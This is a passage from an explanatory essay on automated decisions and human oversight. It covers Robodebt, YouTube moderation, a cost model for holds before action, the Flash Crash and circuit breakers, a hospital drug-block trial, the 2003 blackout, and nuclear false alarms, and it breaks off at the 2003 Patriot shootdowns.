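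Even if human involvement accounted for the whole difference, adding people to all the software-only cases would have prevented about 16,000 false findings and left about 28,000 across both groups. A 44% reversal rate is very high for accusations of fraud. It suggests that staff were often working from the same flawed flags and rules as the software and lacked enough independent information to correct them.

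### YouTube without most of its reviewers

YouTube's own transparency figures give a before-and-after comparison with lower stakes for each decision. Software normally picked out many of the videos that might break the site's rules, and people reviewed them. When the pandemic kept reviewers away from the office in March 2020, YouTube let the software remove more videos by itself.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
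|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | about 50% |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled, and its reinstatements almost quadrupled. The number of removals it reversed on appeal rose from about 7 to 14 per 1,000. The true number of wrong removals must have been higher in both periods, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal.

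This comparison is also imperfect, because the first period includes the first two weeks of the new arrangement. More importantly, YouTube had set the software to remove more. It said in August 2020 that, with fewer reviewers, it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled. Some of the extra mistakes therefore came with taking down more harmful videos, and the figures don't measure how many harmful videos would otherwise have stayed online.

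YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals so that people could correct mistakes. It generally did not issue a strike, a penalty that can lead to an account's closure, for a video that no person had reviewed. In September 2020 it said it was bringing back more human reviewers because they were better at judgements that depended on context.

A creator whose video disappears for a few days can lose income and viewers, but YouTube can restore the video quickly. Robodebt's victims had to find old payslips, sometimes while debt collectors were pursuing them. One woman in Glenn's report emailed the department for an explanation in November 2016, and the system sent her debt to a collection agency less than three weeks later.

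### Are people any better?

All of this could make human decision-making look better than it was. Woods argues in *Robophobia* (2022) that an algorithm should be judged by whether it performs better than the method it would replace, and that people often refuse to make this comparison, treating a machine's mistake as a scandal while accepting a larger number of human mistakes as normal.

Woods gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The state's governor shut down the test programme. Human drivers were involved in crashes that killed 1,010 people in Arizona that year, and the governor made no special announcement about them. Woods also cites experiments in which patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the machine was more effective, and research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas outperformed clinicians'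 judgement.

People also discriminate. Woods describes hiring as notoriously biased, and cites a study in which an algorithm found signs of disease that doctors had missed on the X-rays of patients from underserved groups. Keeping a human decision-maker for safety may therefore preserve a source of unfairness that automation can remove.

Some of Woods's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He cites Tesla's claim of one crash every 3.34 million miles when its semi-autonomous features are on, and compares it with a US average of one every 492,000 miles. But the Tesla figure comes from the manufacturer, a human driver was supervising the car, and drivers tend to use these features on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Woods's general argument doesn't depend on this comparison, though, and he accepts that people can also trust machines too much.

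His test does not justify Robodebt. The previous method used payroll records for the fortnights in question, while the new one estimated fortnightly income from an annual total. Anyone comparing the two on people with irregular work would have preferred the old one. The test does show a drawback of the manual process, which left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined. Some of the people involved had received money they were not entitled to, and the officers' limited time protected them as well as people who owed nothing.

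The department could have used software better by automating the arithmetic and keeping the duty to get people's fortnightly earnings from employers. Glenn was satisfied that the online system could calculate a debt correctly when someone entered the right earnings.

### The rule, the checks and the volume

Robodebt combined a bad rule, the removal of checks and a huge increase in the number of cases. Each cause multiplied the harm from the others, so assigning each a percentage of the harm makes little sense. Asking what would have happened without each one is more useful.

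Without averaging, the debts would have had to be based on real earnings, and almost none of the unlawful ones would have been raised, because averaging made them unlawful. People would still have received confusing letters and struggled to find old records, but the software would not have filled in made-up income for the fortnights they couldn't account for. Staff had already applied the averaging rule by hand for a year before it was automated.

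If the department had kept averaging but still required officers to ask the employer first, the bad rule would have affected far fewer people. The useful part of the old check was the payroll record. An officer who only repeated the averaging calculation could have slowed the letters down and might have heard a good explanation on the phone, but would have had no better evidence than the software about someone who did not respond. Michigan's 44% is consistent with this.

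The bad rule could reach so many people because the volume of interventions grew. At the old pace of 20,000 a year, officers would have made about 90,000 interventions in the scheme's four and a half years. Even if each had led to an unlawful debt against a different person, the total would have been less than a quarter of the 400,000 or more people affected.

Software accounts for only part of this growth. Cases rose fivefold, from 20,000 to 100,000 a year, when staff stopped contacting employers in 2015, though extra staff may explain some of that rise. The planned increase to 783,000 the next year was nearly eightfold, and this was the increase that depended on the online system. At its old pace, the office would have needed at least twenty years to raise debts against 400,000 people under the same rule.

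## Does a delay before action prevent harm?

A delay before an action, called a hold here, prevents harm only if someone or something can find the error in the meantime. Robodebt's 21-day wait before calculating a debt did little for people who never answered, because no officer had to look at their files during it.

Delay can also mean slowness in correcting an error that is already doing harm, which lengthens T, the time to stop, and nearly always makes matters worse. A delay can also occur in a feedback loop, where someone keeps adjusting a process according to its latest results. The delay means each adjustment responds to old results, which can make a steady process swing back and forth.

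### Swings caused by late information

Suppose the manager of the benefits office finds 100 more files waiting than she wants. Each week she orders enough overtime to clear half the excess in her latest report. If the report shows a backlog below her target, she sends clerks home early enough to close half the gap. The table shows the excess each week, first with up-to-date reports and then with two-week-old reports.

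| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reports | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports two weeks old | 100 | 50 | 0 | −50 | −75 | −75 | −50 | −13 | 25 |

With old reports, she keeps ordering overtime for two weeks after the backlog has reached her target. She then overcorrects the other way, and by week 8 the files are piling up again. These swings slowly die out, but they would grow if she tried to clear 70% of the reported excess each week. Clearing only 10% would avoid the overshoot, but the backlog would take much longer to come down. So someone working from late information has to make gentler corrections, and adding a hold to such a loop can destabilise a process that worked well before.

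### What a hold can catch

A simple model of a hold starts from the assumption that a hidden error has the same chance of surfacing in every hour, at a rate λ. The chance that it is still hidden after D hours is e^(−λD), so a hold of length D catches a share 1 − e^(−λD) of the errors. The net value of the hold, per action, is

V = p × h × (1 − e^(−λD)) − c × D

where p and h are, as before, the share of actions that are harmful and the harm each of these does, and c is the average cost of delaying an action by an hour. Every action pays the cost, including the correct ones.

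If errors take two hours to surface on average, λ is 0.5 per hour. The table uses invented values for the rest: 1% of actions are harmful, each harmful one costs $1,000, and an hour's delay costs $1.

| Length of hold | Errors caught | Harm avoided per action | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 39% | $3.93 | $1.00 | $2.93 |
| 3 hours | 78% | $7.77 | $3.00 | $4.77 |
| 4 hours | 86% | $8.65 | $4.00 | $4.65 |
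| 8 hours | 98% | $9.82 | $8.00 | $1.82 |
| 24 hours | about 100% | $10.00 | $24.00 | −$14.00 |

More errors are found in the first hour of a delay than in any later hour, because fewer remain hidden as time passes. The best length for the delay is ln(p × h × λ / c) / λ, or about 3.2 hours in this example. If p × h × λ is no larger than c, even a short delay does more harm than it prevents. That would happen here if only one action in a thousand were harmful.

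If nobody reviews the action during the hold, λ is zero and the hold catches no errors, however long it lasts. A hold also can't catch errors that surface only after the action. Knight Capital's new code was on the servers for days before the first order that used it, and CrowdStrike could have held its faulty file for a week without learning anything unless a computer ran it. Some decisions leave too little time for a useful hold, such as when officers have only minutes to judge a missile warning.

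The model also defines h as the harm that only a hold can prevent, so h is small when an agency can easily undo an action. Two further assumptions matter for the cases below: each hour of waiting causes the same loss, whatever the action, and people behave the same way whether or not they expect a hold.

### When speed is a moral matter

The model adds all costs together, regardless of who bears them. Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, argues that the speed of automated decisions raises moral questions that a focus on inputs and outputs misses. He disputes the assumption that speed is neutral or automatically good, but doesn't claim that it is always bad.

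Part of Susser's argument concerns what a decision-maker can know. A social media post reading "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" looks like a threat, but later posts may reveal that the writer's friend had just lured him to a surprise party. A better classifier could not have used those later posts, because nobody had written them yet. In the model, λ depends on how fast the thing being judged unfolds, so faster computers do not raise it. Susser grants that the missing context sometimes never appears. Waiting also leaves real threats online, a drawback he says designers must weigh.

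Speed also makes it possible to prevent conduct that people used to punish afterwards. A platform can block a post after the user clicks but before anyone else sees it. Susser discusses the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that near-perfect enforcement locks in the errors of a badly written rule. Such enforcement also prevents breaches that the supposed victim would have tolerated, such as fans sharing a song when the musician is happy for them to do so.

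Judging people more often can also change what is being judged. Checking every second whether an electronic ankle tag has left the house only makes a yes-or-no check more precise. A credit score, however, is meant to sum up someone's behaviour over a long period. When a credit bureau updates it constantly, each misstep counts at once, and the borrower has less time to notice a problem and fix it.

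Susser is also concerned about who gets the benefit of time. He cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 report that Facebook sent posts by celebrities and politicians to slower human review, while its ordinary system removed other users' posts first. Some US lenders fit cars with devices that can disable them as soon as a borrower misses a payment. They use these mostly on people with poor credit, while borrowers with better scores get time to catch up. An institution can therefore give a hold to some people and deny it to others, and an average value of c won't show this difference.

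Societies have often settled how fast a decision should be made. The US Constitution promises a speedy trial, but people expect legislatures to deliberate slowly. New software can change these speeds without anyone having decided to. In Indiana's automated welfare system, which Susser describes from Virginia Eubanks's research, call centres were measured under the contract on how quickly they responded but not on whether their decisions were right. Susser also warns that a fast first decision may only move the slow work to an appeals office. YouTube, for example, added appeals staff in 2020.

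His argument is conceptual and doesn't show how much an extra hour would improve accuracy. Financial markets provide some evidence on that, because exchanges impose holds by rule and record the results to the second.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. According to the two federal market regulators, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, a large investment fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

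This created a feedback loop with a delay of up to a minute. The program's selling added to the volume, particularly when other traders resold the contracts, and higher volume made the program sell faster. If each contract it sold had led to more than about eleven contracts of trading, its sales would have kept growing, since 9% of eleven is roughly one.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Short-term traders could absorb only a small part of that. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, Kirilenko and colleagues found. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

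Terrence Duffy, who chaired CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told a Senate subcommittee that the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). Part of the fall came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. One stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price low enough to trigger others, and these triggered another 150-contract order, which took the price down to 1,056. More stop orders would have followed.

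At that point the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then set a new price by auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

The pause broke a chain in which each sale triggered the next, and it gave buyers time to enter orders. Five seconds could be enough because many of those buyers were programs, for which λ is best measured per second. The regulators similarly wrote, in a passage reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), that a pause gives traders time to reassess and algorithms time to "reset their parameters". The device went off at least 77 times in 2010, mostly in energy and agricultural contracts, so it was not reserved for rare crashes.

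One recovery isn't enough to show that the pause caused it. The price might have recovered anyway, and Duffy had an interest in crediting his own exchange. A large fund that tracks the same index began to recover at about the same moment without a pause of its own. That doesn't rule out an effect from the pause, because traders constantly exploit price gaps between that fund and the E-mini, so a recovery in the futures would have raised the fund's price too.

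Individual shares had no comparable pause that applied everywhere they traded. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. The New York Stock Exchange did slow trading in some falling shares, but Duffy argued that orders then moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers, where prices kept falling. The times he gave support this for Accenture and Procter & Gamble, which reached their lows after the exchange had slowed trading in them, but not for his third example, 3M, which reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in it.

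Regulators soon introduced trading pauses for individual shares across all US exchanges. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but worried that it could be too short after major news. People need more than five seconds to read an announcement and work out what a company is worth.

### Halts that traders can see coming

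Pausing one part of a connected system can take away information that people need in another. This happened on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell steeply at the opening and trading was halted 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that investors buy and sell as if it were one share. When trading stopped in some of the shares inside a basket, traders could no longer tell what the basket was worth, and some funds sold for far less than the shares they held were worth.

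Market-wide halts last much longer than the futures pause. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare markets with and without such a halt. In the model, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Traders call this the magnet effect.

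In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen explains to Vereckey how the prospect of a halt can cause selling. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, even if bad news arrives. Anyone who expects a halt therefore has a reason to sell before it starts, which pushes the price closer to the threshold and leads more people to expect the halt. The five-second pause gave traders much less reason to sell early, because being unable to trade for five seconds carries little risk.

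The researchers then looked at trading in E-mini contracts from 2013 to 2020. As the market moved nearer to a halt, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose faster close to the threshold. This fits the model, although markets tend to become more turbulent as they fall, whether or not a halt is near.

The clearest failure was in China, which introduced a market-wide halt with a threshold of only 5% in January 2016. The halt was triggered on two of the first four days, and China quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and contributed to higher volatility. Chen's explanation is that Chinese share prices normally move more than American ones, so the threshold was close enough for ordinary bad news to set off the rush.

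The four US trading halts in ten days of March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, are harder to judge. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most. It concluded that, on balance, the halts helped to stabilise the market. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the threshold and suspects that the market would have coped without a halt.

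These views are compatible because one concerns what happened after the halts and the other concerns whether they were needed. According to the working-paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation and how much is sensible risk-sharing. Chen would rather trigger halts on direct signs of disorderly trading than on price alone. This would avoid halts when prices are falling for a good reason, and might also make halts harder to anticipate.

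### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 instructions for payments totaling $951 million from the central bank's account there. The New York Fed carried out five of the instructions, worth $101 million, and held the other 30 for review.

One of the five was a $20 million payment to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. A bank on the route noticed that "foundation" was spelled "fandation" and asked about it, which stopped the payment, and the money went back. The remaining $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and the thieves moved most of it through casinos.

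Questions about individual payments therefore saved about $870 million, or 91% of what the thieves had requested. This was partly luck, because the Fed's screening reportedly flagged the word "Jupiter", which appeared in both the address of the Philippine bank branch and the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. The query was unrelated to the theft, but the money stayed in the account while staff investigated. A hold can prevent harm even when it is placed for the wrong reason, as long as the person reviewing it can see the real problem.

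Delay also helped the thieves. They struck just before the weekend in Bangladesh, which begins on Friday, and disabled the printer that would have shown staff the payments. By the time staff in Dhaka understood what had happened, it was the weekend in New York. Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines, and on Tuesday the thieves withdrew money even though Bangladesh Bank had already asked the receiving bank to stop the payments. Each of these routine closures lengthened T. The Fed's hold worked because the money stayed where it was while the Fed's question went unanswered, but once the money had reached Manila, the thieves could withdraw it while a message went unanswered.

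### Making people wait for advice

In the cases so far, the delay gave someone time to receive new information. A short wait might also help a person think harder about the information already on the screen. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them suggestions, which were sometimes wrong.

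One design made people wait 30 seconds before they saw the system's suggestion. Another had them make their own choice first, and a third showed the suggestion only if they asked for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than showing the advice with an explanation did, though people still accepted some of it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking. An employer who added such a wait could expect complaints from staff, and might see little improvement among those who most needed help.

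Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Participants were shown an AI's prediction of how students would perform and made their own. More time made them less likely to stick with the AI's prediction when it was wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time on cases where the AI had low confidence. Combined with an explanation, the extra time improved results when the AI had low confidence and was wrong.

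Spending extra time on doubtful cases makes sense under the hold model, because p is higher there and the delay does no more harm than in other cases. But this works only if the AI has low confidence when it is wrong. A bad rule like income averaging produces equally exact-looking figures for everyone, so an office that reserved its extra time for uncertain cases would never spend any on the cases the rule gets wrong. The experiments also used waits of seconds and decisions with no serious consequences. A hospital gives a better idea of what happens when waiting can hurt someone.

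### A block that delayed treatment

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Doctors dismiss between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to research cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Strom and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial of a block that doctors couldn't simply click away (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

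The trial involved warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. When a doctor ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, the software blocked the order. The doctor could phone the pharmacy for an exception or state that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia. Doctors gave that reason only seven times. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the doctor about the risk, as was usual.

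Nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals took part from August 2006. An alert had the desired result if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened with 57% of 194 alerts in the group with the block and 13.5% of 148 in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

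The hospital's ethics board at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group a block that seemed certain to work. After about six months, it ended the trial because the block was keeping patients from getting drugs on time. Two patients waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Another waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it when it was needed to prevent infection.

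Sources disagree about whether this injured anyone. Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, said that none of the four was harmed. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". The records review is the better evidence. The delays were dangerous enough for the board to act without waiting for an injury.

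At the control group's rate, roughly 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired result, but 111 did. The block therefore changed the outcome of about 85 alerts and led to four serious delays, or about one for every 21 changed outcomes. It did more good than harm only if more than one in 21 of those changes prevented something as bad as one of the delays. Nobody can tell from the trial whether that many did, because the researchers counted orders and did not measure how much bleeding the block prevented.

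The study counted a response as desired if the order did not reappear within ten minutes. A doctor who wrongly gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed would therefore also count as a success. The researchers found the four cases only because they had arranged monthly checks for such harm.

These delays lasted up to three days, but a phone call to the pharmacy takes minutes, so the length of the hold itself was probably not the main problem. Some clinicians may have taken the refusal as final, or meant to come back to the order and not done so. The message may have encouraged this. It described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, and its instructions for anyone ordering warfarin were to stop the antibiotic first. It had no exception for a patient who urgently needed warfarin and could not stop the antibiotic.

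The trial also shows why the average harm from delay can mislead. Most patients would be unharmed by waiting an hour for a prescription, but a few could be seriously harmed. A hold that covers both groups needs a quick, well-known way to override it, and someone has to follow up blocked orders that are never resubmitted. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, Strom said hospitals should reserve hard blocks for cases where there is no alternative, such as an order for isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. After the trial, the two hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

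### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had stopped working at 2:14 p.m., and the operators did not know it. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's main lines touched trees and shut down, and the remaining lines had to carry their load.

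The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that the operators could probably have prevented it by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before another major line, Sammis–Star, shut down at 4:06 p.m. The blackout eventually cut off about 61,800 megawatts, some 40 times as much. Waiting grew more dangerous as each further line failed and put more load on the others, even though it may seem prudent to wait for better information before a step as drastic as deliberately blacking out part of a city. With no working alarms, the operators also learned little new while they waited.

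The task force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. An operator who expects to be blamed for an unnecessary local blackout, but not for failing to prevent a regional one, has a strong reason to delay.

After the Sammis–Star line failed, most of the collapse took only a few minutes, too little time for people to control it. Automatic switches called relays disconnected one line after another. Relays protect equipment by acting almost instantly when a line has a short circuit, but some, including the one on Sammis–Star, responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit. An overloaded line can often run for several minutes without damage. A short delay on those relays might have slowed the spread, but the control room operators needed to act before Sammis–Star failed.

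## What did human doubt contribute in nuclear warning and air defence?

Officers in missile warning centres have more often faced false alarms than alarms that stayed silent during a real failure, as at FirstEnergy, and they have had far less time to check. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine could have taken much less. From January 1979 to June 1980, US officers held 147 conference calls about signals that might have been missiles heading for North America, but none was an attack. Hart and Goldwater reported these figures to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), after investigating two of the worst alarms.

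The US system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars to detect the missile itself some minutes later. Something that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar as well. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a backup site in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newer radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, bypassing NORAD's computers.

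Officers could call three levels of conference. Duty officers held the lowest among themselves. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders and started measures to protect aircraft from a strike. A missile attack conference would have included the president, and by October 1980 nobody had called one.

### A simulated attack on real screens

On 9 November 1979 the command posts' screens showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to test software whose simulated attack somehow crossed into the live display, and says NORAD never managed to reproduce the failure. Newspapers had instead reported that someone loaded the wrong exercise tape.

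The simulated attack looked plausible because its designers had meant it to. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to the White House that officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw discrepancies within 60 seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites detected no launches. The officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident.

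By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Brown concluded that the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". He had an obvious interest in reassuring Carter, but his account explains why the officers judged well. They had data that the faulty display had not affected.

### Random twos

The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of those zeros to twos at random. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, describes the sequence of events on 3 June.

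| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

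The duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fit no pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. SAC's staff also phoned NORAD, whose screens were clear because their data came by another route.

SAC's bomber crews started their engines despite the duty officer's doubts, because he had instructions to alert them on any sign of attack. Starting engines was easy to reverse, and a real attack would have left the bombers only minutes to escape. After June, SAC told its duty officers to first compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data under most conditions. The comparison would expose another faulty chip but could leave the bombers less time to escape.

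NORAD meanwhile installed a program to catch the error. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration as before, hoping to find the fault. The false warnings came back, the new program missed them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. But NORAD's officers immediately said they had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

Even so, better software could have made the same check. The officers had an advantage in June because they could make a comparison nobody had thought to program. Until then, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts. It then added a display of its outgoing messages and a program that compared each message with the data that had gone into it.

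Doubting the warnings also carried a risk. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had rejected the data, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one.

### How close was it?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both statements can be true, since a crisis can fall short of war, and the Soviet leadership did complain to Carter after the November alarm. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided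 with Soviet missile tests or a period of high tension.

*Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes one such test, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands in March 1980. The exercise set off a threat assessment conference because one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the test software had failed that night, the sensors would have shown four real launches while the display showed hundreds, and officers would have had only minutes to work out why.

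An alarm on 3 October 1979 was harder to dismiss because it came from a sensor. One of three west coast radars reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer should technically have called Brzezinski and Brown into a wider conference. The staff considered doing so but did not do it at once. Odom was on the line at four in the morning and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

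The best-known story from these years has much weaker support. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in 1996 that Brzezinski had told him about a 3 a.m. call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when a third call said it was a false alarm. Gates wrote that exercise tapes had caused the alarm, which points to November 1979, and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) uses that date. But Kimball (2019), in an almost identical article for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980.

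The call seems more likely to have come in June, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip produced, though 250 isn't. The screens in November showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive. If the call did come in June, Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president over a warning that the duty officers already thought was probably false. Retellings also describe a higher level of alert. Both articles say US bomber and missile forces were on full alert in November 1979, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert that day.

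### What Petrov decided

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The centre's satellite system reported a missile launched from the United States, followed by four more. It had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket motors.

Petrov had no power to launch anything. RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning to the people who could approve a counterattack. After about five minutes he recorded a malfunction instead, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). He could not be sure he was right until the missiles failed to arrive, about 23 minutes after the alarm.

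Years later, he gave several reasons. Five missiles seemed too few for an American first strike, he didn't entirely trust the newly installed system, and the ground radars still showed nothing minutes later. He also said it was more gut feeling than logic. These are his own recollections, and the story only reached the West in the 1990s, through a Soviet general's memoirs.

Nobody can verify Petrov's reputation as the man who saved the world, because it depends on what his superiors would have done with the warning. They might have launched, or they might have seen that radar had detected no missiles and waited. Petrov certainly kept a false alarm from reaching them as a report of a real attack, at a time when they were unusually likely to believe it.

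His reasoning from the small number of missiles was also less reliable than it looks in hindsight. It would not have helped him recognise the simulated attack of November 1979 as false, because that attack was as large as a real one. It could have misled him if the United States had first fired a few missiles at the Soviet leadership, as Soviet planners feared. The radars' failure to detect any missiles was better evidence, but it took longer to obtain.

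### The same reasoning in a crisis

How far silent sensors should reassure someone depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If the other sensors always stay silent in a false alarm, and would miss a real attack with probability m, then by Bayes's rule

odds of an attack after checking = odds before checking × m

In this example m is 1%, and all the figures are invented.

| | Calm period | Crisis |
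|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack, from the alarm alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance after the other sensors show nothing | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 400 |

Two equally careful officers with identical screens would therefore reach estimates that differ 250-fold. This is part of Sagan's worry about political tension. An officer who expects an attack also tends to read unclear evidence as confirming it, which the formula leaves out.

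### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's crew had good reason to fear waiting too long. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 crew members on another American ship, the *Stark*, which never fired back.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial airway and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. One had briefly picked up a military code and linked it to the airliner, which had taken off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The investigators concluded that some of the crew then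 unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they were expecting, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so he relied on what others called out. One officer said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had judged that the aircraft was no threat. These doubts did not change his decision, because the people who had them were not the ones reading out the altitude, and the gunfight was taking up much of everyone's attention.

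Petrov trusted his own expectations over a computer that was wrong, and the crew of the *Vincennes* did much the same when their computer was right. Software that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, but it would also have let through an attacker flying level.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March it hit a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April it hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

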